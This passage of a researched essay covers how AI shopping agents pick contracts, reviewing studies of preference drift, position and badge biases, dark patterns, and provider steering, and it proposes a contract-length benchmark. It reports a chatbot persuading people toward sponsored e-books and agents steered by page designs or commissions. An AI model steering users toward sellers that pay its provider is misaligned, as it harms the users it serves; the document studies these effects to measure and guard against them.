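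She also doesn't know what she would have had otherwise. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which a chatbot's persuasion made people much more likely to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. When the researchers later offered people a choice between their book and $1, they found no significant sign that the persuaded group valued their books less. The steering may have done no harm, or this measure may have been unable to detect it.

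A person's later verdict on a commitment is more useful alongside a record from the day she signed. The agent can save the notice it showed her, her reasons and her own forecast, because people remember having changed less than they actually did. A year later, it can ask her whether she would sign today and, separately, whether the decision was reasonable given what she knew then.

A company could also measure how much contracts change people's preferences. When a long and a short contract look equally good for a customer, the company could choose one at random, with her consent. If customers with long contracts later like the service more than those with short ones, the longer contract probably caused the difference. The company would still have to decide whether to judge the contract by customers' old preferences or their new ones.

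### Keeping up with changing preferences

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can follow a change in taste. Software simulated 40 people giving orders to a household robot and 20 people shopping online. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, learned each person's tastes over repeated tasks and then took a test without help. The researchers then changed the tastes, for instance from Coke to Sprite, and repeated the training and the test. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each version of the agent got right.

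| Version of the agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32% | 45% | 28% | 27% |
| Asks questions before acting | 54% | 36% | 34% | 56% |
| Receives corrections after mistakes | 68% | 68% | 39% | 67% |
| Both | 71% | 69% | 41% | 70% |

In the household tasks, the version that could only ask questions did worse after users' tastes changed than the version with no memory. Its notes on the old tastes made the orders seem unambiguous, so it stopped asking. In shopping, the three versions with a memory scored higher after the change, perhaps because of the second round of training, so the table doesn't isolate the harm the change caused.

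Liang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that an agent that learns from its first mistake after each change in preferences makes about one mistake per change. Without such corrections, its mistakes keep accumulating as it does more tasks. One mistake matters little when the agent buys an unwanted can of Coke, but the mistake could be signing a three-year lease. The simulated people reported every error, while a real person may say nothing about a subscription she has forgotten. The agents also only had to notice that preferences had changed, which is easier than forecasting the change before signing.

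### Position, badges and first offers

An agent also has to choose well among the contracts on offer. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products at a time, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025.

All three models favoured products in the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to about 8% or 9%. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. A phone company could try to steer agents towards its two-year plan by putting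 it at the top of the page with a "most popular" badge.

Agents may also stop looking too early. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Depending on the model and the market, the customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time. An agent that accepted a landlord's first offer would never ask for a break clause. Giving the agents 100 search results instead of three reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

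Work from 2026 suggests that these biases vary a good deal. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models on average recommended the first hotel on a list only 3.7 percentage points more often than the fifth, but one older Gemini model favoured the first by about 26 points. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found position effects mainly when models used less reasoning effort. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that GPT-4o almost never chose the more expensive of two identical pairs of headphones, but that an appeal to authority could offset a price difference of about 20%.

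The strongest agents of late 2026 may do better than these models. But test results can go out of date quickly. Allouah and colleagues found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched it from choosing the bottom row more often to choosing the top row more often.

### Hidden renewals and pre-ticked boxes

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks containing dark patterns, which are page designs that manipulate the user. The designs led agents to the outcome the seller wanted in over 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people.

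*SusBench* (2025) found a smaller gap between agents and people, using 313 tasks on 55 real websites. Both avoided pre-selected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided buttons meant to shame them more than 85% of the time. The low rates are a problem for long contracts because a seller can hide a renewal with a pre-ticked box or in small print. Resistance to shaming is less of an advantage for agents if people already resist it.

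*Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) uses another set of tests, TrickyArena, that includes pages selling a premium membership. It records only whether the agent finished the task and whether the design fooled it, so a $5 mistake counts the same as a $500 one.

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tests a situation closer to a hidden renewal. In its simulated car-rental market, AI models played the renters, their assistants and the sellers. Each rental came with a pre-ticked extra that the renter could cancel online before a deadline buried in the agreement. Renters cancelled in time on 36% of rentals without an assistant, 93% with an assistant that only gave advice, and 97% with one that could cancel for them. When the seller accepted cancellations only by phone, the rate fell to 13% even with an assistant.

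Huang and Xiao also let sellers change their prices and fees in response to the assistants. Renters with an assistant then saved $8.70 a day, down from $13.70, while those without one paid about the same as before. This slightly eases the concern about the lost subsidy from the previous section, but the simulated renters read the terms on 82.5% of days, far more often than real shoppers do.

### The missing test of contract length

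No published test seems to let an agent choose a contract's length for someone whose preferences may change, or to measure how well the agent weighs an exit fee.

Ning's experiment probably comes closest to testing this. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, chose between two subscriptions with setup charges, usage allowances and credits. The contracts varied in length, but the model couldn't choose the length or leave early, and the service's value over the whole term was known in advance. The model picked the best option 84% of the time when it wrote out the sums for a calculator, and 69% when it received the correct totals but made the final comparison itself.

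Ning then worked out which prices and contract wording sellers would choose in response to each version. In the worst stable outcome for customers, they gained 53 units with the totals and 33 with the calculator, even though the calculator version was more accurate. This result could disappear with a different sample of contracts.

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models negotiate an 11-week service contract and then carry it out. The customer's instructions give each service a fixed value, so her preferences don't change.

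### When the provider earns from the contract

An agent may choose the wrong commitment length because its provider earns more that way. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, uses Amazon's shopping agent as an example. The agent can buy from other shops, but Amazon benefits from keeping customers in its app and could steer them towards its advertisers. The brief doesn't show that Amazon does this. It objects that customers can't know how the agent weighs Amazon's interests against theirs.

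Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting with fields such as finance and health care. They propose four obligations:

- disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent
- don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm them
- use the data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to other uses
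- get her explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions

Disclosure may not be enough, because the user rarely sees the options the agent rejected. This is a particular problem with contract length. A user who reads that her agent "may earn a commission" still doesn't know that it passed over a 12-month plan.

American law doesn't yet impose this duty on AI providers in general. A bill by Senator Mark Warner would ban agents from benefiting at their users' expense, but it was still a discussion draft in August. Article 12 of the European Law Institute's model rules on digital assistants requires disclosure, though the rules aren't law either.

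Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can already act under consumer law. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built it. Breaking the law can cost them up to 10% of worldwide turnover. In one of its examples, a service whose agent finds customers the cheapest deals has to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. By that standard, an agent that searched only two-year phone contracts should disclose that.

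Users are unlikely to enforce such duties themselves because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, steering is usually invisible to the user and costs each person little. A tester can look for steering by running the same case with and without a payment to the agent's provider. Suppose a phone company pays the provider $100 for each 36-month contract and nothing for a monthly plan. The tester counts how often the agent switches to the longer contract when the payment is present, and measures what the switch costs the customer. Outsiders who can't turn the payment off could check whether the agent's mistakes tend to favour the sellers that pay.

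### A test that researchers could run now

A test of contract length could use the language course, which costs $50 a month or $480 a year. The tester creates 1,000 simulated students, half with a drift rate of 2% a month and half with 8%. The agent isn't told any student's rate, but it gets a file on each one with old messages, past subscriptions and lesson records. Suppose the best possible reading of a file identifies the student's drift rate 80% of the time.

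| How the plan is chosen | Average cost per student |
|---|---|
| With knowledge of when each student will lose interest | $392 |
| With the best possible reading of the files | $452 |
| Monthly plan for everyone | $467 |
| Annual plan for everyone | $480 |

The best available policy costs $452 per student, so reading the files well saves $15 per student compared with choosing the monthly plan for everyone. An agent that averages $459 has achieved about half of that saving. An agent that averages $475 would have done better to ignore the files and choose the monthly plan every time.

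The tester knows the drift rates, so she can keep luck out of the score by judging each choice on its expected cost instead of waiting to see what happens. Choosing the annual plan for a student with an 8% drift rate counts as an $85 mistake, even if that student stays all year.

The full test would use real contracts, with their exit terms scattered across several documents, and a choice of one, 12 or 24 months. It would also include some savers who need a lock, so that an agent that always chose flexibility would lose points. The tester would then repeat each case with one change:

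- The student writes to the agent on an unusually enthusiastic day. Her drift rate is the same, so the choice should be too.
- The long plan comes first on the page, carries a badge or has its renewal box ticked in advance. If the terms are the same and the agent can untick the box, the choice should stay the same.
- The provider earns a commission on the long plan. This shouldn't affect the choice either.
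- The exit fee changes. A tenant with a one-in-three chance of leaving each year should take yearly terms if the three-year lease in the earlier example has a $5,700 fee, but the three-year lease if the fee is $3,800.

After the contract is signed, the simulation would run month by month. Each student would lose interest at a random time and then take fewer lessons, and the agent could question her, cancel or do nothing. The agent's score would include every payment after she loses interest, every exit fee, and $1 for each question, which is the earlier estimate of what her time answering it is worth. The agent would also forecast her chance of leaving, and the tester would grade those forecasts with a Brier score.

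The test would be fairly cheap. Ning ran 33,048 decisions in just over six hours on a single graphics processor. A leading model would cost more, but testing five versions of each of 1,000 students would take only 5,000 signing decisions, plus the monthly reviews.

### What the test would miss

The main weakness is the use of simulated people. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* warns that they are not reliable stand-ins for real ones, as the simulated renters who read the small print on most days show. The tester also has to invent a pattern for how preferences drift. If she assumes that novelty wears off in three months, the test rewards agents that assume the same, whether or not it is true. Repeated surveys of real people's preferences could supply more realistic patterns.

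The sellers in the test don't respond to the agent, so an agent with an excellent score might still lead real sellers to raise exit fees. Being stuck with a course also doesn't make the simulated students like it more, and the agent can't talk them into liking it. If the test included either of these effects on students, the tester would have to decide how much weight to give a student's later self before she could calculate the best policy, and her principals might disagree with that decision.

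Filling some of these gaps will require a study that follows real customers until their contracts end. Results for a two-year contract would arrive two years after signing, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model that chose the contract. Researchers could still test the newer model using the data on how people's preferences changed.
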